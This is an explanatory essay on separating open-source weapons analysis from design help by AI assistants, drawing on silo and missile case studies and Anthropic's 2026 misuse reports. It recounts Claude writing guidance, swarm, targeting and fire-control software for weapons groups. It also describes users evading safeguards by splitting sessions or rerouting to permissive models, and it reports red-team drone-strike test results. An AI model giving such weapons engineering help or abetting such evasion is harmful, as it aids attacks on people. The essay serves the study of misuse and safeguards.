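# Where AI assistants should draw the line between assessing foreign weapons and helping design them

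## How analysing a weapon differs from designing one

Open-source weapons analysis uses public material, such as photographs, satellite images, test notices and trade records, to judge whether a weapon exists, how it performs or how many there are. Weapons design is the engineering that produces a weapon. Both use much of the same physics and software, and often the same documents. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude receive requests for both, sometimes in nearly the same words, and the companies that run them have to decide which to answer.

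A threat assessment is a judgement of what a weapon could do, to whom and how soon, made to inform warning, defence or policy. Design support is help that moves someone closer to a working weapon, including help with its software, testing, fault-finding and specifications. Knowledge is dual-use when it serves peaceful or defensive purposes as well as harmful ones. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with the other means they have. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry on missiles offers almost none. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a primer for diplomats, describes AI as both a possible aid to weapons programmes and a tool for detecting them.

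### Who analyses weapons, and what they find

Arms-control institutes, journalists, academics and government analysts all assess foreign weapons. They count launchers, estimate ranges, identify munitions from wreckage or video, and list which units have which missiles.

One of their best-known findings dates from the summer of 2021, when Decker Eveleth was an intern at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. According to Middlebury, the center's parent institution, a search through commercial satellite images turned up a field of missile silos in the Chinese desert. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. A year earlier, the US Defense Department had put China's entire ICBM force at around 100 missiles.

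Most of the pictures showed only the shelters that the builders had put up over each silo construction site. Eveleth recognised the type from a Chinese missile training area, where silo parts had lain in the open beside the same kind of shelter. A few of the Yumen images also showed a round excavation before the cover went on. The shelters stood about 3 km apart across some 700 square miles. Trenches, presumably for cables, ran from each suspected launch control centre to ten silos. The images came from Planet, a company whose satellites photograph wide areas almost daily at a resolution of 3 metres. Sharper satellites cover about 30 square miles per image, too little to have found or mapped the site.

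Lewis and Eveleth were open about what they could not determine. Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China was digging more silos than it had missiles so that an attacker would not know which to hit, while Eveleth was neutral. They also corrected their start date for the construction after older images showed work they had overlooked.

The Federation of American Scientists announced a second missile silo field at Hami within a month, and a US Air Force institute publicised a third in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021) observed that commercial satellites had broken governments' near-monopoly on this kind of discovery. The findings fed a public debate about how the United States and China might avoid an arms race. The Pentagon's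 annual report on China did not give the three fields' locations and layout until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

That same Pentagon report judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Commercial satellite imagery is good for finding silos but much worse for showing what is in them. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the Federation's team, which uses such imagery to watch the fields, has not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's judgment, and that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted signals.

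Analysis can also work on a single object. After missiles exploded in the Iranian town of Lamerd, US Central Command said that one of them, visible in security-camera footage, was consistent with an Iranian cruise missile, the Hoveyzeh. In *Apparent Length of the Munition That Struck Lamerd, Iran*, Lewis tested this claim by measuring the missile in the footage. New York Times journalists had located the cameras and the explosion, and a building of known height and distance gave the scale needed to convert the missile's length from pixels to metres. Lewis got 4.6 metres, give or take 0.7. That range includes the American Precision Strike Missile, which is 4.0 metres long, but not the Hoveyzeh, which is slightly over 6. The weak point is that the estimate is 0.6 metres longer than the American missile. Lewis attributes this mainly to motion blur, which nobody can calculate without the cameras'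 shutter speed. Most frames in the released videos had been enlarged by 20 or 40 per cent, and anyone who measured one of those would get a length of about 5.4 or 6.6 metres, which could account for Central Command's reading.

Field guides teach similar methods. *Introduction to Photogrammetry* (Jespersen, 2019), written by an architect for the consultancy Armament Research Services, explains how to work out an incoming munition's path from the perspective in an image, which would not help anyone build a missile.

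### One set of equations, two directions

Analysing a weapon begins to overlap with designing one when the analyst asks how well the weapon performs. To work out an existing weapon's range or accuracy, the analyst uses the same equations that a designer uses to work back from a desired range or accuracy to a weapon.

Analysts and designers can also use the same programs. *GUI Missile Flyout* (Forden, 2007) describes a free missile-flight simulator that Forden, an MIT academic, wrote so that more people could take part in debates over North Korea's missiles and missile defence. The user enters each stage's empty and fuelled mass, burn time, diameter and specific impulse (a measure of engine efficiency), and the program draws the flight path. Someone designing a new missile could enter the same kinds of values. The *HGVS user manual* accompanies a comparable simulator for hypersonic glide weapons,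 built because most open writing on them was "abstract and speculative".

The V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London, Antwerp and other cities in 1944 and 1945, shows how much analysing a weapon overlaps with designing one. Its figures have been public for decades, and three of them are enough for a first estimate of its range: its mass at launch (about 12.5 tonnes), its mass once the fuel has gone (about 4 tonnes) and its exhaust speed (about 2 km per second).

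Analysts check such numbers before using them. *The A-4 Rocket*, an appendix to the British official history that draws on German sources (A-4 was the rocket's development name), gives 12.7 tons at take-off, 3.9 tons without fuel and an exhaust speed of 6,700 feet per second, or 2.04 km per second. Imperial War Museums gives about 12,650 kg at take-off and 2.8 tons without fuel or warhead; the warhead adds about one ton. McCutcheon's *German V-2* lists a sea-level specific impulse of 203 seconds, which multiplied by the acceleration of gravity gives an exhaust speed of 1.99 km per second. These sources support the round figures. Analysts can also check the acceleration at lift-off, which in g is thrust divided by weight, minus one, according to *Rockets & Launch Vehicles*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The listed thrust of 25 tons gives 0.97 g, and the German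 figure was 0.9.

The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel, if neither gravity nor air holds it back:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ burnout mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the V-2 this is 2.0 × ln(12.5 ÷ 4), or about 2.28 km per second. An object thrown at 45 degrees over flat ground, with no air, lands at a distance of

range = v² ÷ g

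where v is its speed and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. That comes to about 530 km. The real maximum was about 320 km, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Missile, Surface-to-Surface, V-2 (A-4)*, so the first estimate is about two-thirds too high.

Most of the error comes from gravity, which pulls on the rocket for as long as the engine burns. According to TU Delft's lecture slides, only a rocket that burnt all its fuel in an instant would avoid this loss. The V-2 burned for up to 65 seconds. It would have lost 640 metres per second if it had climbed straight up, but it tilted as it climbed, so the loss was nearer 540. Air resistance slowed it further. The recorded top speed was 3,600 miles per hour, or 1.61 km per second, for which v² ÷ g gives a range of 264 km. But the engine cut out about 32 km up and 24 km downrange, which adds those 24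 km and roughly 30 more for the longer fall, for a total of about 318 km. The same calculation puts the top of the flight path near 89 km, within the published 50 to 60 miles (80 to 97 km).

The close match is partly luck, and it relies on the recorded top speed. An analyst who subtracted the speed lost to gravity but ignored air resistance would get about 360 km. Bad inputs cause larger errors because range grows with the square of speed. McCutcheon gives a gross weight of 23,000 lb (about 10.4 tonnes), which no other source supports, and using it lowers the first estimate from 530 km to 375 km. Using the engine's efficiency in a vacuum instead of at sea level raises the estimate to about 730 km.

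### What the calculation leaves out

In 1936 Walter Dornberger, the German artillery officer in charge of the programme, set the requirements for the rocket: a one-ton payload, a range of 172 miles, a spread of two or three miles at the target, and a size that road vehicles could carry. A designer can use the range formula to work back from 172 miles to a speed of about 1.65 km per second, then use the rocket equation to work back from that speed to a ratio between full and empty mass. But countless imaginary rockets have the right ratio, and the equations don't show which of them can be built.

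The first successful flight came six years later, in October 1942. In mid-1944, only months before the V-2 entered combat, its makers still had no complete parts list. The engine alone posed several problems that the range calculation does not cover. It needed pumps that could move a great mass of propellant every second, a way to mix that propellant so that it burned evenly, and a way to cool a chamber whose interior, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 Rocket* notes, was hot enough to melt steel. The rocket also had to steer, hold together, and carry a warhead that did not go off early. The calculated range was 320 km for every V-2, but according to the museum's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*, many broke up or exploded in the air and around 15 per cent never left the ground because of malfunctions.

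Forden's simulator has the same gap. It applies one drag curve to every missile. When calculating maximum range, it can tip a slow-climbing missile over faster than a real one would turn, because it doesn't model the missile's body breaking. Forden flags this error, which is tolerable in a policy analyst's range estimate, but whether the body breaks is central to a designer's work.

The protection that missing engineering gives depends on what is missing. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, surveyed experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and traced the work from research through acquisition and production to weaponisation and delivery. They found that many hurdles remain even for a group that already has the dangerous material. Their case is strongest for things that a group must obtain, handle or manufacture. It is weaker for software, where the AI models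 of late 2026 are far ahead of those the experts were considering. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) states that models cannot yet machine an airframe but can write guidance code.

### Four features that separate the tasks

The V-2 example suggests that the direction of reasoning can help tell the two tasks apart. A question is usually analysis if it starts from a known weapon and is about what that weapon can do, and usually design if it starts from a wanted range, payload or accuracy and is about how to get a weapon that meets it. But analysts also study weapons that nobody has built. Forden's article gives a calculated range of 5,738 km for a rocket fired from a giant gun, a concept of the engineer Gerald Bull. Threat assessments often have to cover what a country could build next. Anyone who wants design help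 can also describe the weapon they have in mind as if it already existed.

Analysis and design also differ in the level of detail they require. Analysts seldom need more precision than their sources can support. Forden finds that an early warhead separation reduces the range of Iraq's Al Hussein missile by 14 km out of nearly 700, and few policy arguments depend on a finer figure. A builder needs dimensions, tolerances, materials and settings, because the parts have to fit. The relevant detail is about how to make the weapon. Lewis's account of the Lamerd missile is detailed down to the single pixel, but all of that detail concerns cameras and buildings.

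Another difference is whether someone could build or run the output. A paragraph on how a drone homes in on a vehicle leaves most of the work undone, far more than code that does the homing. In Anthropic's tests, models wrote code of this kind, which flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. Forden's simulator is also runnable, but that doesn't make it design support. The difference is where the code would run, since an analyst can use a trajectory program at a desk but it would serve no purpose aboard a missile.

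The last feature is whether the answer fixes a problem in someone's project. In Anthropic's tests, the model wrote flight code, launched, received the flight track, sensor log and onboard camera frames, then changed the code and launched again. Engineers work this way, but outside analysts almost never can, because they don't have the missile's own data. Someone who sends a sensor log and an error message has the machine or is simulating it. That person may belong to a university rocket club, so this feature only identifies engineering, and other evidence is needed to show that the product is a weapon.

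These last two features, runnable output and a live project, deserve the most weight. Direction and detail depend heavily on the question's phrasing, which is easy to change, but it is harder to disguise what an answer must contain to be useful.

### Tasks that fall between

Reverse engineering starts as analysis and can end as design. Investigators take apart a recovered drone to learn who supplied its components, but a rival manufacturer takes one apart to copy it. After 1945 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all collected V-2s, and by examining them learned both what had hit London and how to begin building large rockets of their own. The work is analysis when it produces a supplier's name or a range estimate, and becomes design when it produces drawings that a workshop could follow.

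Countermeasures are hard to classify for a different reason. A defender must know how a weapon fails in order to stop it, and the weapon's maker can use the same knowledge to fix it. Jamming satellite navigation, for example, is among the simplest defences against drones. One of Anthropic's tests asked models to write code that kept a drone on course when its satellite signal was jammed or faked. Both attacker and defender would read the same literature on jamming, and an assistant can explain to either of them, in general terms, why it works. But writing code that defeats jamming helps the attacker improve the drone. Some countermeasures, such as interceptor missiles, are also weapons themselves.

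An engagement simulation models a fight between particular weapons, such as a salvo of missiles against a defended port. Defence ministries use these models to decide how many interceptors to buy, and a crude model can be enough for that. As a simulation gets closer to the real machine, it becomes a way to test designs. Anthropic's simulated drone used Betaflight, firmware that real hobby drones use. The company warns that nothing substitutes for tests on hardware, but code written for real firmware is closer to use on a real drone than a spreadsheet of hit probabilities is.

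Explaining a failed test may be the hardest case, since an analyst and a designer can ask the same question word for word. Outside analysts study footage of failed foreign launches, and their conclusions help governments judge how soon a missile will be ready. The same explanation would help the missile's owner find the fault. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, quotes a case from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) in which a group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back to the company's model Claude within hours to find out why. The attached material distinguishes the two kinds of request, because an analyst has public video and the owner has the flight data.

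### How an assistant declines

Companies publish usage policies that set out what their models may be used for. To apply these policies, developers train the model to decline some requests. A trained model can also answer in part. For example, it might estimate a foreign missile's range and explain the physics, but decline to help tune a guidance system. A company may also run a classifier, a separate automated system that labels requests or answers, for example as weapons development or not, and blocks those in a prohibited category. Anthropic added classifiers for weapons requests after finding misuse, and says they will be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual-use.

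A developer can send a blocked question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic did this with questions that tripped certain safeguards when it released its model Claude Fable 5, and in most cases users saw a notice of the switch.

The two kinds of control tend to fail in different ways. A model can answer part of a request, such as by giving the range but withholding controller tuning, while a classifier that only labels and blocks must allow or stop the whole request. A classifier tuned to words such as "missile", "burnout" and "range" would often block requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. It would stop the V-2 calculation, which needs only a few published figures and a pocket calculator, but allow a request to stabilise the flight controller of an unnamed vehicle.

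## What AI models have contributed to weapons work

The main public evidence that people use AI assistants to build conventional weapons is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report that Schneier quotes on the Yemeni rocket test. It covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to write software or specifications for weapons and the systems that aim them. In the other two, one user bought goods for Russian customers and another studied a foreign weapon.

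Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware and public records, whereas Anthropic could read the users' own requests.

### A guided rocket and a drone swarm

The group in northern Yemen had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, in place of human software engineers. Claude adapted an open-source autopilot to the group's flight computer, wrote and tuned control software, and ran a flight simulation. The group managed several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

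The rocket's test flight apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, though it saw only part of the effort. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The company banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

A small team of freelancers in Russia set out to build a swarm of drones that fly into their targets and explode. From mid-May 2026, they used Claude Code to write the software that coordinates the swarm and steers each drone to its target by camera. A small language model on board was to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The design let it pick targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. The team set a point in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine, as the demonstration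 target.

The team ran the software in simulation and loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight. The team claimed to have money from Russia's Ministry of Defence, among others. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state body. So the summary in *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), that models are helping "U.S. adversaries" develop kamikaze drones, is slightly oversimplified. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to the group had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic also banned this group's accounts.

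Both groups already had hardware and knew how to work with it, so Claude contributed mostly programming labour. Users in all four development cases tried to hide what the work was for, for example by splitting it across many sessions.

### Targeting software and a naval proposal

A defence researcher in China used Claude to build a suite of about 16 software modules for suppressing air defences. The suite took an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts as input, calculated what the radars could detect and estimated how well jamming would work. It then ranked the targets and assigned jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. The user made 12 versions, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including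 the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and banned the accounts. It does not report whether any military unit has the software.

Much of this resembles the engagement simulations that defence ministries and think tanks run. A Taiwanese planner could use the same coverage calculations to learn which radars an attacker could blind. The targeting instructions that Claude drafted in Chinese and the flight assignments are harder to explain as assessment, because they are useful mainly to someone planning the attack.

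The anti-torpedo case was further from any hardware. A user in China, posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, had Claude draft the specification for a fire-control system, the logic that aims and times a weapon against an incoming torpedo. Claude also wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a set of briefing slides. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. The user also had Claude write parts of the control software and a plan for testing them.

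The specification was meant to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer, and certification and operational testing were still to come. Anthropic thinks the intended customer was the Chinese navy but could not name the organisation behind the account. It banned the account for breaking its rule against weapons design and its rules on which countries it serves.

### Buying parts

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek suppliers for goods including German magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, aircrew oxygen systems, and encryption systems. This work was neither analysis nor design. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes that concealed the final customer, and calculated how the price would rise at each step of the route. In briefings to a superior, the user described the arrangement as a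 way around European trade controls. The same account also worked on a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

Some of this trade was apparently under way, since in one message the user changed the recipient on an order they described as already shipped. The user cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers for some orders, but Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customers for the others had any such ties. It banned the account and set up monitoring for new ones. The company points out that each request looked mundane. The requests concerned quotes, tender documents and suppliers' addresses, as would those of someone sourcing oxygen masks for an airline.

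### The study of a microwave weapon

The remaining case is the hardest to classify. A user in China claimed to write on defence intelligence, edit an internal publication and lead a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, the user asked Claude about directed-energy weapons, which attack with beams of energy instead of projectiles. One of these, a vehicle-mounted weapon that directs high-power microwaves at drone swarms, had become public only days before.

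The user worked through more than a dozen open and commercial databases, ranked the public sources by credibility, and drafted disclosure requests to a foreign military programme office. The user had Claude estimate which device probably generates the microwaves and who probably supplies it, and update the probabilities as more material came in. Claude also mapped the reported ownership of the suppliers. The products included a 23-page report on one foreign military's microwave programmes and a checklist for monitoring them over the next 12 months. The briefings were for senior Communist Party, military or state security officials.

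Almost every step would be normal work at an arms-control institute. Lewis and Eveleth also used public material to reach a claim about a foreign weapon and stated how sure they were. The four features that separate analysis from design also point to analysis here. The user started from an existing weapon, the detail concerned suppliers and programmes, nothing in the output could run, and the user had no project of their own to fix. Anthropic separates this case from the four in which people developed weapons.

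Yet Anthropic reports that the goal was to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. It doesn't explain how it knows this. The user may have stated the goal, or the company may have inferred it from the readership and the questions, which would be weaker evidence. The products Anthropic describes don't include any drawings, component specifications or countermeasures. Identifying the microwave source and its maker is a step towards copying the weapon, but equally towards estimating its reach or how many the supplier could deliver, which any defence ministry would want to know about a rival's new system.

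Anthropic also banned this account, but it does not name a rule that the analysis broke. In the anti-torpedo and procurement cases, it cites both its usage policy and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic does not support users in China, whatever they ask, so the ban does not show that it would treat the same questions from a researcher in Washington as misuse.

Some of the anti-torpedo user's work was very similar. Claude used public information to compare the user's planned system with US anti-torpedo and anti-submarine programmes, then wrote a Chinese-language briefing on US Navy systems. On its own, the briefing could have come from the microwave team. But this user was also writing a specification, control software and a test plan, and could use the comparison to work out what performance the new system had to match and to argue for buying it. All the evidence of design is in that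 other work, so an assistant that saw only the comparison would have had no good reason to refuse it.

Open-source work can also do harm without becoming weapons design. The same report describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The user drew only on public sources: ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, satellite imagery, websites that exposed naval movements, and captions on military photographs, which the user turned into a roster of US personnel. The user designed no weapon, and Anthropic does not count the case among its six weapons cases. Finding the Chinese silo fields was also open-source work on military locations, but silos don't move and the findings informed a debate about the size of an arsenal, while the handbooks tracked ships and included recommendations on what to attack.

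### How much one company's account can support

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic summarises conversations that only it has seen. Anthropic itself saw only what users typed or uploaded. Press accounts such as Basu's and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) retell the weapons cases without adding independent evidence. Anthropic also has a policy position to defend, since its companion paper on model capabilities argues for protecting the democracies' lead in computing chips. But the basic facts are easier to believe because a company gains little from admitting that its product wrote guidance software for a missile group.

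The way Anthropic selected its six cases is a bigger problem. It says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it found. They can't be used to estimate how often people ask Claude for help with weapons, or what share of weapons questions come from analysts, students and journalists. Anthropic also doesn't report how many legitimate users its weapons safeguards turned away.

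The cases also don't measure uplift. Anthropic concludes that Claude shortened the anti-torpedo user's timelines, which is plausible for a 200-page proposal, but nobody observed the same user doing the job without a model. The group in Yemen had an open-source autopilot, hardware and some expertise before it started using Claude. Without Claude, it might have reached its failed test a few months later or not at all.

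Other companies' disclosures do little to fill the gaps. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) comes closest, with a short passage on military research by Iranian state-backed hacking groups. They asked Google's assistant, Gemini, about particular drone models, anti-drone systems, satellite jamming, Israel's missile defences and the jamming of F-35 fighters. One group used Gemini to translate and explain public information on defence systems. Google describes only research, with no design work. It found the users by tracking known hacking groups, so the questions were suspicious because of who asked them. Models could also do far less engineering when the report was published.

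Google's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the use of AI in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven operations: two scams, four influence campaigns and one attempt to gather information on people in the United States. None involves conventional weapons. OpenAI's disclosures of June and August 2026 also concern influence campaigns. Information about weapons questions to ChatGPT comes mainly from the press and concerns poisons and biology. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal finding that hundreds of users asked how to make bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said most of the queries were about poisons.

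Other companies may not have looked for this kind of work, or may have found it and not disclosed it, so it doesn't follow that missile engineers prefer Claude.

### Drone software in simulation

On the day the threat report came out, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published experiments on the same kind of engineering. It gave each model a written brief, basic programming tools and a simulated quadcopter with a camera, in an environment with wind and sensor noise. The model could revise its flight code after each launch and had 12 launches per trial, or 15 in the payload test. Conditions varied randomly between launches, so a model could not memorise a scenario, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

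In the strike test the drone had to reach a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away within 90 seconds, without satellite navigation. The team marked the vehicle in the first camera frame, and the model's code had to do the rest. Each model had 540 launches, with five trials of 12 in each of nine settings, which ranged from a parked car in an empty field to camouflaged or evading vehicles. In the payload test the drone dropped three dummy weights per flight, and a flight counted as a hit if the median miss was within five metres.

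The team tested four Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside its maker's control.

| Hits, per cent | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, parked and easily visible car | 80 | 70 | 53 | 15 | 5 |
| Strike, car at road speed | 47 | 20 | 17 | 1.6 | 0 |
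| Strike, all nine settings | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Payload, still target | nearly all | 92 | nearly all | 83 | 92 |
| Payload, target moving at 3 m/s | 76 | 77 | 69 | 53 | under half |
| Payload, weaving target in gusts | 28 | 4 | 7 | almost none | almost none |

The strike rates count every launch, including early ones made while the model was still finding its mistakes, so a model's final code may be better than its score. Each model had only 60 launches per strike setting, in five batches, each developed from one program. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is far too large to be chance, but the smaller gap between the two Mythos models may be due to chance.

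Performance fell quickly as the task became more realistic. When the moving car's colours blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it on 8 per cent of launches and no other model hit it at all. No model could consistently handle camouflage, evasion or decoys. Opus 5 did best partly because it worked more carefully. It changed about 9 per cent of its code between launches, against 25 per cent for Mythos Preview, and it was the only model to write a small simulation of the drone and test its code there before using a launch.

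A third test covered navigation. With accurate satellite signals, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away and the Mythos models just under 30, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept using the bad signal and missed by well over 100 metres. All of the models failed when the signal was falsified slowly and subtly.

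These were simulations that used a much simpler image than a real camera produces, and the team did not measure uplift. It regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because they had no internet access, no finished code to borrow and no human partner to catch their errors. That is reasonable for writing code but less clearly right for a working weapon, since a real camera, airframe or jammer could break software that worked well in the simulator.

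Another of the team's tests has more to do with analysis, though the team presents it as a measure of how well models could find people. Models had to work out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. Across 6,000 photos, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, Opus 5's was 181 km and Kimi K3's was 385 km. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing where street scenes are, have a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures. Investigators rely on the same skill. Lewis could measure the missile over Lamerd only because journalists had worked out where the cameras stood.

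### What refusal achieves

If a weapons builder can get the same help elsewhere, refusing may do little except frustrate analysts. According to Pearl, reliable textbooks are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. Open-weight models are a stronger reason to doubt that refusing helps, because no company can ban a person who runs Kimi K3 on their own machine. The air-defence researcher already had a self-hosted model connected to the targeting software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

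Users go elsewhere when a model refuses them. In May 2026, Claude blocked a request to help write a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers and banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and adapted the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

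Refusing to explain the range equation or how homing generally works protects almost nothing, because anyone can find this in a textbook. The Yemeni group could have bought textbooks on guidance too, but it still used Claude as its programmers, because it needed help reading flight logs and correcting code. Refusal therefore achieves the most on live engineering work and the least on the published physics and open-source assessment that analysts ask about.

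The drone tests show that in September 2026 a user forced to switch from Opus 5 to the open-weight model Kimi K3 lost considerable capability. The strike rate across all settings fell from 20 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and the ability to cope with jamming disappeared. The loss was small for simpler tasks, with Kimi K3 hitting a stationary target with its payload on 83 per cent of flights. Refusal therefore hinders a weapons builder more when the software is difficult, provided that the main obstacle is software and not a lack of engines or explosives.

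The one real case of such a push comes from biology. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because the company's safeguards blocked the work on the stronger ones. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical and well below what a stronger model would have given. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment fits the gap between models in the drone tests.

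Refusals can also expose a project. The chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request and led Anthropic to warn other AI companies and government authorities about the platform. Nobody gets such a warning when the model runs on a private computer. Anthropic's claim that its bans "shut down the whole operation" in the weapons development cases is overstated for Yemen, where the group kept its offline toolkit. The bans ended the use of Claude by the accounts Anthropic could find, but how much they delayed any weapon is unknown.

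Anthropic expects open-weight models to catch up with Opus 5. Once one of them can do what Opus 5 did in these tests, refusals by closed models will no longer keep that level of help from anyone. Refusals will then matter only for what the newest closed models can do beyond that level.

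## What the AI companies' rules forbid and allow

Anthropic has since rewritten the usage policy it largely relied on when it banned the accounts in its weapons cases. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Both companies ban weapons development but not weapons analysis, and how they treat the work in between is much less clear. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese and European developers set their own terms, so they may allow a request that breaks the rules at Anthropic or OpenAI.

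Companies write usage policies for the people who use their models, and anyone who breaks one can lose access. They also write instructions for the model on what to put into an answer and what to leave out. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the Model Spec. The two kinds of rule can give different results for the same request, because a rule for users can depend on the purpose of the work, which users know but the model can judge only from the conversation.

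### Anthropic's weapons clauses

The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is titled "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" and has six clauses. The first bans using Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and other systems meant to deliver "lethal or destructive force". The ban includes "retrofitted hardware", which would cover a hobby drone fitted with an explosive charge. It also includes the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems". Anthropic doesn't define this phrase, but it presumably excludes parts of a weapons system that aren't used for fighting, such as the heating on a warship.

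All five verbs describe work on a weapon. None of the six clauses includes assessing, estimating, comparing or explaining, so the ban doesn't cover counting silos in satellite images or measuring a missile in security-camera footage.

The next clause extends the ban to software and components for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It covers operating such software as well as developing it, so a user who runs someone else's targeting program with Claude's help also breaks the rule. Because it also covers components, someone who writes only the image-recognition module of a homing drone can't argue that the module is harmless by itself. Another clause bans putting weapons on drones, vehicles and other unmanned platforms, and developing delivery systems for weapons.

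The clause on buying and selling is narrower. It bans acquiring, selling or transferring weapons *illegally*, and evading licensing or export controls on them. A defence ministry that used Claude to compare interceptors before a lawful purchase would not break it. The Moscow procurement manager is a harder case, because magnetometers and solar wafers are not weapons. The policy's general ban on illegal activity refers to the laws of the user's own jurisdiction, and European trade controls are not Russian law. Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves settle the case regardless of these points.

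Anthropic has a separate clause for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, with a longer list of banned activities. Users may not design, synthesise, produce, acquire, operate, test or deploy these weapons, or plan their deployment. The ban on acquiring them is not limited to illegal acquisition. The clause also covers explosive devices, precursors and delivery mechanisms, and it names uranium enrichment as an example of weapons-critical technology that users may not develop. Its wording does not forbid an analyst from estimating how soon a country could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, because the analyst is not developing any technology.

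The last clause, on biological and chemical agents, doesn't require a weapon or a hostile purpose. It bans modifying, designing or testing an agent to "adjust or optimize" its lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. The chikungunya grant proposal fits this description, although it was a request for research money. Read literally, "adjust" would also cover weakening a virus to make a vaccine, which Anthropic can hardly have meant to ban.

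### Permission by omission

These rules allow weapons analysis only because they don't forbid it. In Anthropic's policy, the section on computer intrusion exempts security research on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, and the section on surveillance exempts journalism and aggregated analysis, among other things, provided that they don't serve a banned purpose. The weapons section has no such exemption. Its list also begins with "This includes", so the six clauses are examples, and Anthropic could treat other activities as weapons development. An analyst who lost an account could argue that the verbs in the list don't cover weapons assessment, but couldn't cite any sentence that protects it.

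According to the policy, its prohibitions do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll, or to read up on a rival's missile, but not to design its own. The weapons section has no exemption for defensive weapons or for friendly countries. An engineer working on an interceptor to protect a city therefore faces the same prohibitions as the group in Yemen, unless a government contract changes the terms. The opening clause may not cover a jammer, since it delivers no destructive force.

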